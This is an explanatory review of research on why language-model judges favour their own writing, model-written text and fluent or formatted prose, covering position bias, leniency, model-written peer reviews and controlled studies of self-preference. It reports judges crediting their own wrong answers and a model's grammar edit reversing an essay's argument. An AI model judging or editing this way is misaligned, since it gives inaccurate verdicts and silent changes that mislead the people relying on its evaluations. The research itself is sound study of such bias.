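# Why language models prefer their own writing and fluent text

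## What model judges are and what needs explaining

A model judge is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) used to evaluate writing. It scores a single text or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to compare new models, produce training signals for them and check far more output than any team of people could read. Some reviewers and researchers now use them on scientific manuscripts.

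Model judges tend to differ from people in their verdicts. They often rate model-written text above human-written text that people find equally good, and smooth text above rough text with the same content. Some also favour text from their own model. There are several explanations, and the studies behind them do not always measure the same thing.

### Two ways of asking for a verdict

The practice took its present form in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wanted to rank chat assistants by how much people liked their answers, but human ratings were slow and expensive to collect. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge the answers instead, and compared its judgments with about 3,000 expert votes and with votes from visitors to a public website. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

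In the pairwise format, the judge receives a question and two answers and must name the better answer or, in some versions, declare a tie. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines this as a function, f(i, r_m, r_n) → s, where i is the instruction, r_m and r_n are the responses of models m and n, and s is either m or n. The judge prints one letter, but it also assigns a probability to each letter it could have printed, and researchers often use these probabilities. If a judge assigns 0.45 to "A" and 0.30 to "B", its confidence in A is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6.

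Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, measured confidence this way for summaries of news articles. They showed the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the two results. This was useful because changing only the order made GPT-4 reverse its choice in 25% of cases, the older GPT-3.5 in 58%, and Meta's Llama 2 in 89%.

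Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a text because of its place in the prompt, most often the first. A cautious remedy, used by Zheng and colleagues, is to have the judge compare the texts in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts agree.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports that position bias is negligible in five newer judges, at 0.04 or less on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first text. But the test used pairs of identical texts. The judges of 2023 also passed that test, by declaring a tie, yet they showed strong position bias when the answers were similar but not identical. So the result doesn't show whether the newer judges are biased when answers are similar. Soumik also cites another 2026 benchmark in which eight of nine judges always chose option A on pairwise tasks.

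The other format is scoring. A typical prompt, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reproduces, tells the model to act as an expert evaluator, give its reasoning, and then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Here too, researchers can use the model's probabilities instead of the digit it prints. Panickssery and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge that puts 0.6 on "4" and 0.4 on "5" gives a score of 4.4.

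Scoring each text separately is practical for large collections because it avoids comparing every pair, and n texts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning venue, received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting (ICLR, 2026), so comparing every pair would take about 190 million verdicts. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences between texts and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

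Single scores also reflect the judge's leniency, its tendency to score every text high, whoever wrote it. Leniency doesn't affect a choice between two texts because it applies to both. But when a judge scores its own text higher than another judge does, the difference may come from leniency rather than favouritism.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists a third format, listwise judging, in which the judge handles several texts at once. Developers may also give the judge a rubric, meaning a list of criteria, or a reference answer to check against. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, each in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with their default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference answer. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answer in the prompt had misled it.

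### Model judges in peer review

A reviewer model is a judge that scores manuscripts, and it has no reference answer for a new one. It typically works in the single-score format, where it receives the paper and the conference's review form and returns a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a score. Much of this happens unofficially, when a human reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot and submits the review it writes.

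Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran Pangram's detection software on the public reviews for ICLR 2026. The software classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully model-written and found some model involvement in more than half. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure and describes these reviews as almost fully AI-generated. Pangram published the analysis and sells the detector, so its accuracy claims deserve some caution, though the software classed no human reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, as fully generated. ICLR's organisers call the accuracy of such detectors "far from perfect". They ran two and alerted the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a group of papers, only when both flagged a review as entirely generated.

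Some reviewers use language models even when the rules ban them. ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, assigned reviewers to a policy that either banned language models or allowed limited help from them. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey had used one. About 1,500 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, so the share among all reviewers under the ban could be higher or lower. Official uses are more modest so far. For its 2027 conference, ICLR (2026) has offered authors private feedback, which reviewers will not see, from a Google tool built on Gemini.

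These reviews tend to be lenient. Abdulhai and colleagues compared scores on about 9,000 ICLR papers that each received one fully human and one fully model-written review. The model-written reviews averaged 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. (The paper's abstract reports a full-point difference, which does not match these averages.) Reviewers chose whether to have a model write their review, so some of the gap may come from differences between those who did and those who didn't. ICML randomly assigned the policy on model use for a subset of papers and reviewers. The assigned policy had almost no effect on scores, but even the more permissive one allowed only limited help, and many reviewers in both groups broke the rules.

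### Four preferences that look alike

Suppose Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, reviews two equally good manuscripts, one by a person and one by Claude Opus, and scores its own higher. It could have done so because the manuscript came from the same model, because it came from a Claude model, because it came from a language model, or because it read more smoothly, as it probably did.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text more than the text's quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards text by models from the same developer or lineage, as when another Claude model favours Claude Sonnet's text. Judges of all families also share a broader preference for model-written text, choosing it over human-written text more often than people do. A preference for fluent text depends only on the prose, so it would also benefit a human author with a good copy-editor.

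Which of these can tip a verdict depends on the pair in front of the judge. For a Claude Opus judge and texts of equal quality:

| Pair of texts | Self-preference | Family preference | Shared preference for model-written text | Preference for fluent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus against a person | yes | yes | yes | usually |
| Claude Opus against Claude Sonnet | yes | no | no | if one is smoother |
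| Claude Opus against a GPT model | yes | yes | no | if one is smoother |
| Claude Sonnet against a GPT model | no | yes | no | if one is smoother |
| A GPT model against a person | no | no | yes | usually |
| A person's rough draft against a human edit of it | no | no | no | yes |

Many experiments compare the judge's own text with human text, but this comparison does the least to separate a preference for its own writing from other preferences. Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem early. Relative to human votes, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They concluded that their data could not settle whether self-preference existed.

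Later work has not always separated self-preference from a judge's preference for its own model family. Soumik counts a judge's choice of any text from its own family as self-preference, so a Gemini judge that chooses another Gemini model's answer adds to the score. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates the two biases separately, adjusting for the quality of the answers, and finds that they can differ. The older Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias towards their own text, although Claude judges in general gave higher scores to other Claude models. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, marked its own text down. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never score their own output, so any preference they show for other models in their family cannot be self-preference.

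A study of peer reviews shows what such a design can rule out. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, two Harvard researchers, Gary King and Steven Worthington, took 134 human reviews of scholarly papers and had Claude Opus write a counterpart to each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the pairs and chose the Claude review every time. Neither self-preference nor family preference can explain that, since the judge and the author model come from different companies. Three former journal editors, who saw only ten of the pairs, chose the model-written review 87% of the time. If their view is representative, experts share most of the judge's preference, and much less of its 100% rate remains to be explained.

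Panickssery and colleagues use "self" to mean that the same underlying model produced the text and evaluates it, usually under a different prompt. The term does not imply that the model remembers writing the text or has a notion of a self, so a model can favour its own text without recognising it as its own.

### Fluency

Fluency here means smooth, grammatical, confident prose. It belongs to the wording and can change while the content stays put. Take an invented abstract, first as a hurried author might draft it:

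> We tested whether tomato seedlings survive drought better when watered in the evening rather than the morning. For three weeks, we watered 60 seedlings at 8 p.m. and gave another 60 the same amount at 8 a.m. We then stopped watering for ten days. Afterward, 41 of the 60 evening-watered seedlings were alive, compared with 29 of the 60 morning-watered ones. We used only one greenhouse, so we can't say whether the result would be the same in the field.

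And after an editor has been through it:

We tested whether evening watering helps tomato seedlings survive drought. For three weeks, we watered 60 seedlings at 8 p.m. and gave another 60 the same amount at 8 a.m.; we then withheld water for ten days. Forty-one of the 60 evening-watered seedlings survived, compared with 29 of the 60 watered in the morning. We ran the experiment in a single greenhouse and cannot say whether the result holds in the field.

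Both versions have the same design, numbers and admitted limitation. A reviewer of either should ask how the experimenters divided the seedlings and whether the evening group was in a shadier spot. The second version could fairly get a higher mark for clarity, but not for soundness.

A language model that polishes a manuscript may also change its scientific content. Abdulhai and colleagues gave student essays on self-driving cars to three models for revision, in some cases asking them to correct only the grammar. One writer had argued that the perks of such cars do not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed this to claim that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. An experiment that uses a model to make rough manuscripts fluent therefore has to check that the content has not changed.

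Layout has a similar effect to fluency. Soumik gave five model judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain paragraphs and one in markdown, with formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the 57% average for two human annotators. Conference templates fix most of a manuscript's layout, so wording probably matters more in peer review.

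### The proposed causes

Quality explains a judge's preference to the extent that the favoured text really is better. Researchers have proposed four main causes for the rest. A judge may favour its own writing because it recognises the text as its own. It may favour text with low perplexity, meaning text whose next words it can easily predict. Models may share a style and beliefs, including mistaken ones, because they learned from overlapping data, so much of another model's text resembles what the judge would have written. Preference training, which pushes a model towards responses that people, reward models or other models rated higher, may also lead it, when judging, to favour the features that earned those ratings.

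## How much of the preference is bias

A judge that chooses its own text 70% of the time may favour that text unfairly, or the text may be better 70% of the time. Average scores are ambiguous in the same way. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the scores that ten recent judges gave their own output with those they gave other models' output. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored its own output 1.09 points higher and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, while xAI's Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. These raw gaps don't account for differences in quality, and the paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappears in a controlled comparison.

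Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 showed almost no gap, but that does not make them impartial, because they barely distinguished between texts at all. On every criterion, they gave at least 81% of their ratings to two adjacent scores.

Guessing can also look like bias. Suppose a judge cannot tell which of two answers is better and gives each a probability of 0.5. If its own answer is better in only 20% of the pairs, it chooses itself 30 percentage points too often. If its own answer is better in 80% of the pairs, it chooses itself 30 points too rarely and seems biased against its own text. The judge has no preference for its own text in either case. A study that ignores this effect, called evaluator uncertainty, will tend to find the most self-preference in the weakest models.

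### Earned and unearned self-preference

Questions with checkable answers make it easier to separate good judgment from bias. When a judge chooses its own answer, the preference is earned if that answer is better and unearned if the other answer is better. Only an unearned preference can be bias, though researchers often count both as self-preference.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured both kinds of self-preference, which they call legitimate and harmful. They used maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+), where running the code shows whether it works. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families answered every question. Each judge then compared its answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw every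 pair in both orders to limit position bias.

Judges that were better at a task chose their own answers more often. The correlation was 0.80 for maths, 0.82 for facts and 0.77 for code, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the strongest judges, most of this preference was justified because their own answers were correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from Alibaba, chose its own answer in maths pairs with exactly one correct answer, it was right 96.57% of the time. The figure for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 95.16%. On facts and code, both models were right between 81% and 89% of the time.

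Those percentages could be high even if the judges were biased. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 190 of 200 such pairs. If it voted for itself every time without reading either answer, 95% of its votes would still be correct. The paper's finding that strong models are accurate judges has the same flaw. One of the two answers is always the judge's own, so a strong model could score well by always choosing its own.

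Chen and colleagues' other, more revealing measure is how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other was right. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of such cases on maths and 73% on facts. Stronger judges generally did this more often than weaker ones, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

The two results are compatible. In the invented example, the judge might choose its own answer in 186 of the 190 pairs where that answer was right and in 8 of the 10 where it was wrong. Then 96% of its votes for itself (186 of 194) are correct, even though it chooses its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

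Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write down how the two kinds combine. Let Acc be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. Let E be the average probability the judge gives its own answer in those pairs, and U the average probability it gives its own answer in the pairs where that answer is worse. The judge's average vote for itself is then Acc × E + (1 − Acc) × U. A perfect judge would vote for itself at a rate of exactly Acc, so the bias is the difference between the two:

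bias = (1 − Acc) × U − Acc × (1 − E)

The term with U measures undeserved credit the judge gives its own text, and the term with E measures merit it fails to recognise there. If Acc is 0.6, E is 0.9 and U is 0.5, the bias is 0.20 − 0.06, or 0.14. The two errors offset each other, so a poor judge can have a total bias near zero. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on U.

But U has to be compared with a baseline. A perfect judge would have a U of 0, and a judge that guesses would have a U of 0.5. The pairs used to calculate U come from questions the model got wrong, where it probably has trouble telling a good answer from a bad one. Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student in a multiple-choice exam who couldn't have solved the problem unaided and now has to pick an option.

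### Another model's wrong answer as a control

One way to measure the bias is to check whether the judge would have scored another model's mistake just as generously. Suppose the question is how many positive divisors 36 has. The correct answer is 9. The judge answered 8, a reference model answered 9, and a third model answered 10.

The judge first compares its own answer, 8, with the reference model's answer, 9, and gives its own a probability of 0.55. The researchers then replace the 8 with the third model's answer, 10, keep everything else the same, and ask again. This time the judge gives the 10 a probability of 0.45. It therefore gave its own wrong answer 10 percentage points more than another model's wrong answer.

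When several other models also got the question wrong, the researchers average the judge's votes for those models' answers before subtracting. They repeat this for every question the judge got wrong and average the surpluses. A paired t-test then divides the average surplus by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the surpluses divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the judge does not favor its own text, the average surplus should be zero or less.

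Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so for most of them three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) voted on which answer was better. For news summaries, GPT-5 chose the better one.

Roytburg and colleagues used this method to repeat four earlier studies, including those of Chen and Panickssery, across 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. In 44% of the experiments the remaining self-preference was zero or negative, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

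The average hides large differences between judges and tasks:

| Judge | Task | Vote for its own inferior answer | Surplus over other models' inferior answers | Number of inferior answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths (MATH500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths (MATH500) | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Maths (MATH500) | 30.6% | −5.1 points | 144 |
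| Llama 3.3 70B | Facts (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | +22.9 points | 324 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

Qwen2.5-72B, judging maths answers, gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers about 34.1%. Subtracting the second figure from the first reduces its measured self-preference from 54.1% to 20.0 percentage points. Chen and colleagues reported 86% for the same judge and task. One likely reason their figure is higher than 54.1% is that they counted verdicts, whereas Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities. A judge that is 60% confident in its own answer adds 1 to a count of verdicts but only 0.6 to the sum being averaged.

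Qwen2.5-72B got only 20 of these maths comparisons wrong, so the surplus of 20 points is imprecise. This problem is common with strong models, because they make few mistakes to study. But the finding that this judge favours its own mistakes does not depend on those 20 answers, because it also had statistically significant surpluses of 19.3 points on facts and 10.3 points on code.

A negative surplus means that a judge was harder on its own inferior answers than on other models' inferior answers. The results table shows negative surpluses for seven of the eleven judges on maths, although the accompanying text gives the number as five. Negative surpluses also raise the paper's average fall, because they count as falls of more than 100%. For example, a change from a vote of 30.6% to a surplus of −5.1 points counts as a fall of about 117%. The average fall for MATH500 is 98.8%, but it would be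 about 92% if every fall above 100% were counted as 100%.

The control also changes which judges look most biased. On code, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw rates, at 25.8%, but the largest surplus. A developer who relied on raw rates to avoid self-preference could easily have picked the wrong judge.

The results for news summaries are the most surprising, because Panickssery and colleagues reported self-preference on this task. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than they gave other models' inferior summaries. The other models' summaries may have been better, since the method only requires that both texts lose to the same reference text, possibly by different margins.

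Roytburg and colleagues checked for this kind of mismatch. Judges that won more often against the reference models were matched with models that also won more often, with a correlation of 0.85. The overall results held when they used only other models of similar ability, or only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. These checks are more convincing for maths, where two wrong answers can be identical, than for summaries.

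They also measured the judges' uncertainty by its entropy, which is highest when a judge gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and lowest when it is sure. Judges were about as uncertain about their own wrong answers as about other models' wrong answers, again with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers take this as further evidence that uncertainty explains most of the effect. However, the surpluses are better evidence, because entropy does not depend on which answer the judge favours. A judge that gives its own wrong answers 0.7 and other models' wrong answers 0.3 has the same entropy in both cases, despite a surplus of 40 points.

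Reasoning before the verdict doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they first wrote out their reasoning. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen judges showed more self-preference with reasoning than without it.

Because the control replaces one model's answer with another's, it subtracts any general preference the judge has for model-written text over human text. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answers 0.52, other models' wrong answers 0.50 and people's wrong answers 0.30. The surplus is only 2 points, although the judge gives model-written mistakes at least 20 points more than human ones. Uncertainty would not explain this larger gap, but the method would count it as part of the 90%. If the other models include close relatives of the judge, the control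 also subtracts some of the judge's preference for its own model family.

Roytburg and colleagues show that judges often treat their own mistakes much like other models' mistakes. Their method cannot test whether judges prefer model-written text to human text.

### Texts of equal quality

Another approach is to take equally good texts and see which one the judge chooses, but without an answer key it is hard to tell which texts those are. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models respond to 100 everyday requests, such as one for an easy way to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every response from 0 to 10 on five criteria. The researchers averaged the scores and treated two responses as equal if their averages were no more than 0.25 points apart.

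That is a fine distinction for these scorers. GPT-5 and Gemini differed from each other by more than 0.25 points on over half of the responses, and by 0.54 points on average. Averaging their scores should reduce the error, but some of the "equal" pairs are probably unequal. Three experts grouped 1,000 of the responses by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. The researchers had deliberately chosen close cases for this test. (Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, deal with the same difficulty by using gold judgments as a stand-in for quality.)

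Yang and colleagues then measured how often each judge chose its own response over an equal one in both orders. For a baseline, they paired two equal responses by other models, designated one in advance, and measured how often the judge chose it in both orders. They subtracted this baseline from the first rate. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response 74.1% of the time and the designated response 43.4% of the time, a difference of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time and the designated one 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points. Eight of the 20 judges favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models', and three had differences close to zero.

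One of those three, Llama 3.2 3B, chose its own response and the designated response 0.7% of the time each. It almost never chose the same response in both orders, so its verdicts depended on position, and its near-zero bias score is not evidence of fairness.

Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to cancel general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, but it can't do this fully. The designated response will be the longer one about as often as the shorter one, so the baseline will stay below roughly 50% whatever the judge's taste. The judge's own responses, however, may be long every time. LongCat's 30.7 points could therefore come from a special liking for its own text or from responses that most judges would have chosen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might mark down its own responses, or it might write in a way that judges generally find less appealing.

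Other judges' verdicts on the same pairs would help settle this. Every response in the experiment came from a model, so the results again don't show whether judges like model-written text more than people do.

The direction of the bias is still informative. Nine of 20 judges chose their own text less often than the baseline, which would be unlikely if every model strongly preferred its own text. The breakdown by type of request is harder to use. The paper gives the Qwen3 thinking model an overall score of 0.124, but scores between 0.336 and 0.540 on each of the three main types, which make up 86% of the requests. No plausible score on the remaining 14% would bring the average down to 0.124.

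### Accepting a correction

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether a model defends its own draft when offered a correction. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. A model wrote a draft that broke one of the instructions, and the program confirmed that a small edit would fix the error without breaking any other instruction. The model then had to accept or reject the edit in the conversation where it had written the draft. A model from another family, which saw only the task, the draft and the edit, also had to accept or reject the edit.

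Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid corrections, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no clear effect. Guey and Bougault caution that they could have missed an effect smaller than about 13 points.

The comparison also depended on how strict the outside models were. The four author models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of corrections to their own drafts, while the outside models judging the same drafts rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. Llama 3.3 70B rejected corrections about as often as the other author models. It seemed far more open to correction than the outside models, with a gap of 28.2 points, mostly because the outside models that judged its drafts were so strict.

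When models rejected a valid correction to their own text, another model classed 38 of their 39 stated reasons as complaints about a flaw in the edit. In the other case, the model simply preferred its original. One rejected edit included the required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. These explanations may not reflect what caused the decisions, and the instructions leave little room for taste. A model that accepts a correction about commas could still prefer its own argument or style. However, the experiment suggests that writing a text is not enough on its own to make a model defend it against a clear correction.

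### Separating the text, the judge and the pairing

Yang and colleagues' method leaves in the general appeal of the judge's text, and Guey and Bougault's leaves in the strictness of the judges. A complete table can remove both. Each model writes texts, and each model also judges all the texts, including its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, describes each cell of such a table with an additive model:

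y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here y_ij is the share of trials in which judge j chooses a text by author model i over a human text about the same thing, and μ is the overall level. The author effect, a_i, is how attractive model i's text is to every judge. The judge effect, b_j, is how readily judge j chooses any model's text. The term [i = j] is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium. The term e_ij is the remaining noise.

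Consider an invented table with three models:

| Author model | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The diagonal cells, where each model judges its own text, are 0.80, 0.72 and 0.65, and average 0.723. The other six cells average 0.663, so the own-model premium is 6 percentage points.

The subtraction works because every author model and every judge appears once on the diagonal and twice in the other cells of this table. The average author effect and the average judge effect are therefore the same in both groups, so they cancel when we subtract one mean from the other, leaving only the premium and some noise.

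Compared with how often the other judges choose the same text, judge A favours its own by 5 points, B by 7 and C by 6. Comparing how often each judge chooses its own text with how often it chooses the other models' texts would misleadingly make A seem very biased and C modest. A chooses its own text 80% of the time and the others' 62% of the time on average, a gap of 18 points, while C chooses its own 65% of the time and the others' 69%, a gap of −4 points. These gaps are misleading because the other judges also choose A's text more often than C's. B and C choose A's text 76% and 74% of the time, while A and B choose C's 58% and 60% of the time.

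In the table, judges also choose another model's text over a human text 66% of the time. If people chose the model-written texts half the time, the judges' shared preference for model-written text would be about 16 points. That is much larger than the 6-point premium, which doesn't include it. Żatuchin also found a large shared preference, but no detectable premium, in three published tables of five models.

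A table of three models is too small for a reliable test. Żatuchin tests the premium by relabelling the judges in every possible way and counting how often the premium is at least as large as the original. Three judges can be labelled in only six ways. The original premium in the invented table is the largest of the six, but the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 6, or 0.17. With five models there are 120 ways, and the smallest possible probability is about 0.008.

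Adding models usually helps a study detect a premium more than adding trials does, because some of the variation between cells remains however often researchers repeat each comparison. Żatuchin estimates that five models with 200 trials per cell would detect a true premium of 0.05 in 66% of studies. Increasing the trials to 3,000 would raise that to 85%, while increasing the models to eight and keeping 200 trials would raise it to 86%.

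The basic model also needs a separate term for family preference. If A and B came from the same company and rated each other's texts higher for that reason, the mean of the off-diagonal cells would rise and the premium would look smaller than it is.

Other studies apply the same idea without a complete table of this kind. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) takes each judge's scores for three models' answers to the same question and subtracts the human scores and the average preference of judges from other families. The remaining family preference was close to zero for all three families, between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tests judges in several languages, subtracts human verdicts and the preferences of six unrelated judges. Some preference for the author model remained in most pairs of a judge and a related author, although in many of those pairs the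 author was a relative of the judge and not the judge itself.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds a clearer effect in answers to medical questions. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked the same answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). This included judges whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest. General leniency cannot explain the result, because a judge cannot move every answer up a ranking. Answers that appeal to every judge cannot explain it either, because the other judges would also rank them highly. The effect varied considerably between judges and between ways of measuring it.

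So self-preference can remain after controlling for quality, and at least in this case it is not small. But a judge may rank its own medical answer highly because the answer agrees with what the model learned about the condition, rather than because it prefers its own wording. Comparing its rankings with those of other judges cannot distinguish between these explanations.

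## Recognising its own writing

A judge might rank its own medical answer higher than other judges do because it recognises the answer as its own. This explanation holds only if the judge can tell its own text from other text, does so while judging quality without being asked who wrote it, and scores it differently as a result.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A model might identify its own text when asked but never do so while judging. It might also favour familiar phrasing that happens to identify the author, in which case recognition and preference would be correlated without either causing the other.

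### Training a model to know its own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. XSUM pairs BBC articles with one-sentence human summaries, and CNN/DailyMail pairs articles with a few short highlights. Each model was shown two summaries of the same article, one its own and one by a person or another model, and had to identify which it had written. In a separate prompt, it had to choose the better one.

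GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models. The models did worse when given a single summary and a yes-or-no question. Only GPT-4 still showed much ability to recognise its own summaries, though it gave "yes" a very low probability for almost every summary, including its own. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned towards "yes".

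The models also preferred their own summaries, and in every pair the two models' preferences contradicted each other. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a preference score of 0.65 over GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.55 over GPT-4's. If both judged quality correctly, the scores would add up to 1. They add up to 1.20, so at least one model overrates its own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues treat this as indirect evidence of a preference that quality doesn't justify, but guessing can also produce a sum above 1. If GPT-4's summaries are better 80% of the time, and GPT-4 judges them accurately while GPT-3.5 guesses, the sum is 0.8 + 0.5, or 1.3.

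"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" tested whether recognition causes preference by fine-tuning models to change how well they recognised their own summaries. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Each example was a pair of summaries, and the correct answer was the number of the one the model had written. After 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more often it chose them as better, and the relationship was close to linear. The effect was the same when a model was trained on one news collection and tested on the other.

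To check whether the training had taught the models something besides recognition, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They trained two more, one to answer at random and one to always answer "1". All of these models fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference.

That is weaker support than it sounds. The researchers average over the two orders, so a model that always answers "1" gives its own summary an average of 0.5 on both questions and therefore falls on the line. A model that has learned to pick the longer summary may do so under both questions, and would then have equal recognition and preference scores without identifying who wrote either summary.

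Training on recognition could affect quality judgments in the same way. Both questions ask for a choice between two summaries of the same article, so a model trained to answer with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which is better. The experiment shows that training can link the two answers, but it is weaker evidence about where a model's preference came from before the training.

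Panickssery and colleagues also considered the reverse explanation, that a model recognises its summaries because they are better. If fine-tuning had improved the models' writing, that could have explained their stronger preference. But judges gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average of 0.46 against those of the original models, so the writing had not improved. (This leaves out some runs that produced nonsense, such as summaries made up only of the characters "1" and "2".)

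The link between recognition and preference is less consistent for individual pairs of summaries. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, with 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, the τ between its confidence that a summary was its own and its confidence that the summary was better rose from 0.41 before training to 0.74 after 500 XSUM examples. For Llama 2, τ fell from 0.73 to 0.58, even though the model had become much better at recognising its own summaries.

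In a last experiment, the researchers told the judge who had written each summary and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2.

Panickssery and colleagues concede that all this supports their explanation without proving it. They had no human ratings of the summaries' quality and studied only one task. They also claim that, in general, models that are better at recognition show more self-preference, not that a model prefers a particular summary because it recognised that one. In a later control by Roytburg and colleagues, both GPT models judged their own inferior summaries more harshly than other models', which casts doubt on whether there was a bias to explain.

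### Choosing the best answer instead

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) based a test on the security questions that banks use. Ten models each wrote questions whose answers should help them tell themselves from other models. One question asked for an invented entity with three unique attributes. It has no correct answer, so a model familiar with its own habits could, in principle, recognise its own invention. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. The team removed answers that named a model or company, then asked each model to pick out its own answer from two, three or five.

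The researchers concluded that a model asked to find its own answer tends to pick the best one. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Weaker models consistently claimed the answers of stronger ones, and the ten models largely agreed on which answers to claim. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written.

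A correlation between self-recognition and self-preference does not show that recognition causes the preference, because a judge might answer "which did you write?" by choosing the text it thinks is better. Its recognition and preference would then match closely even if it never identified its own writing.

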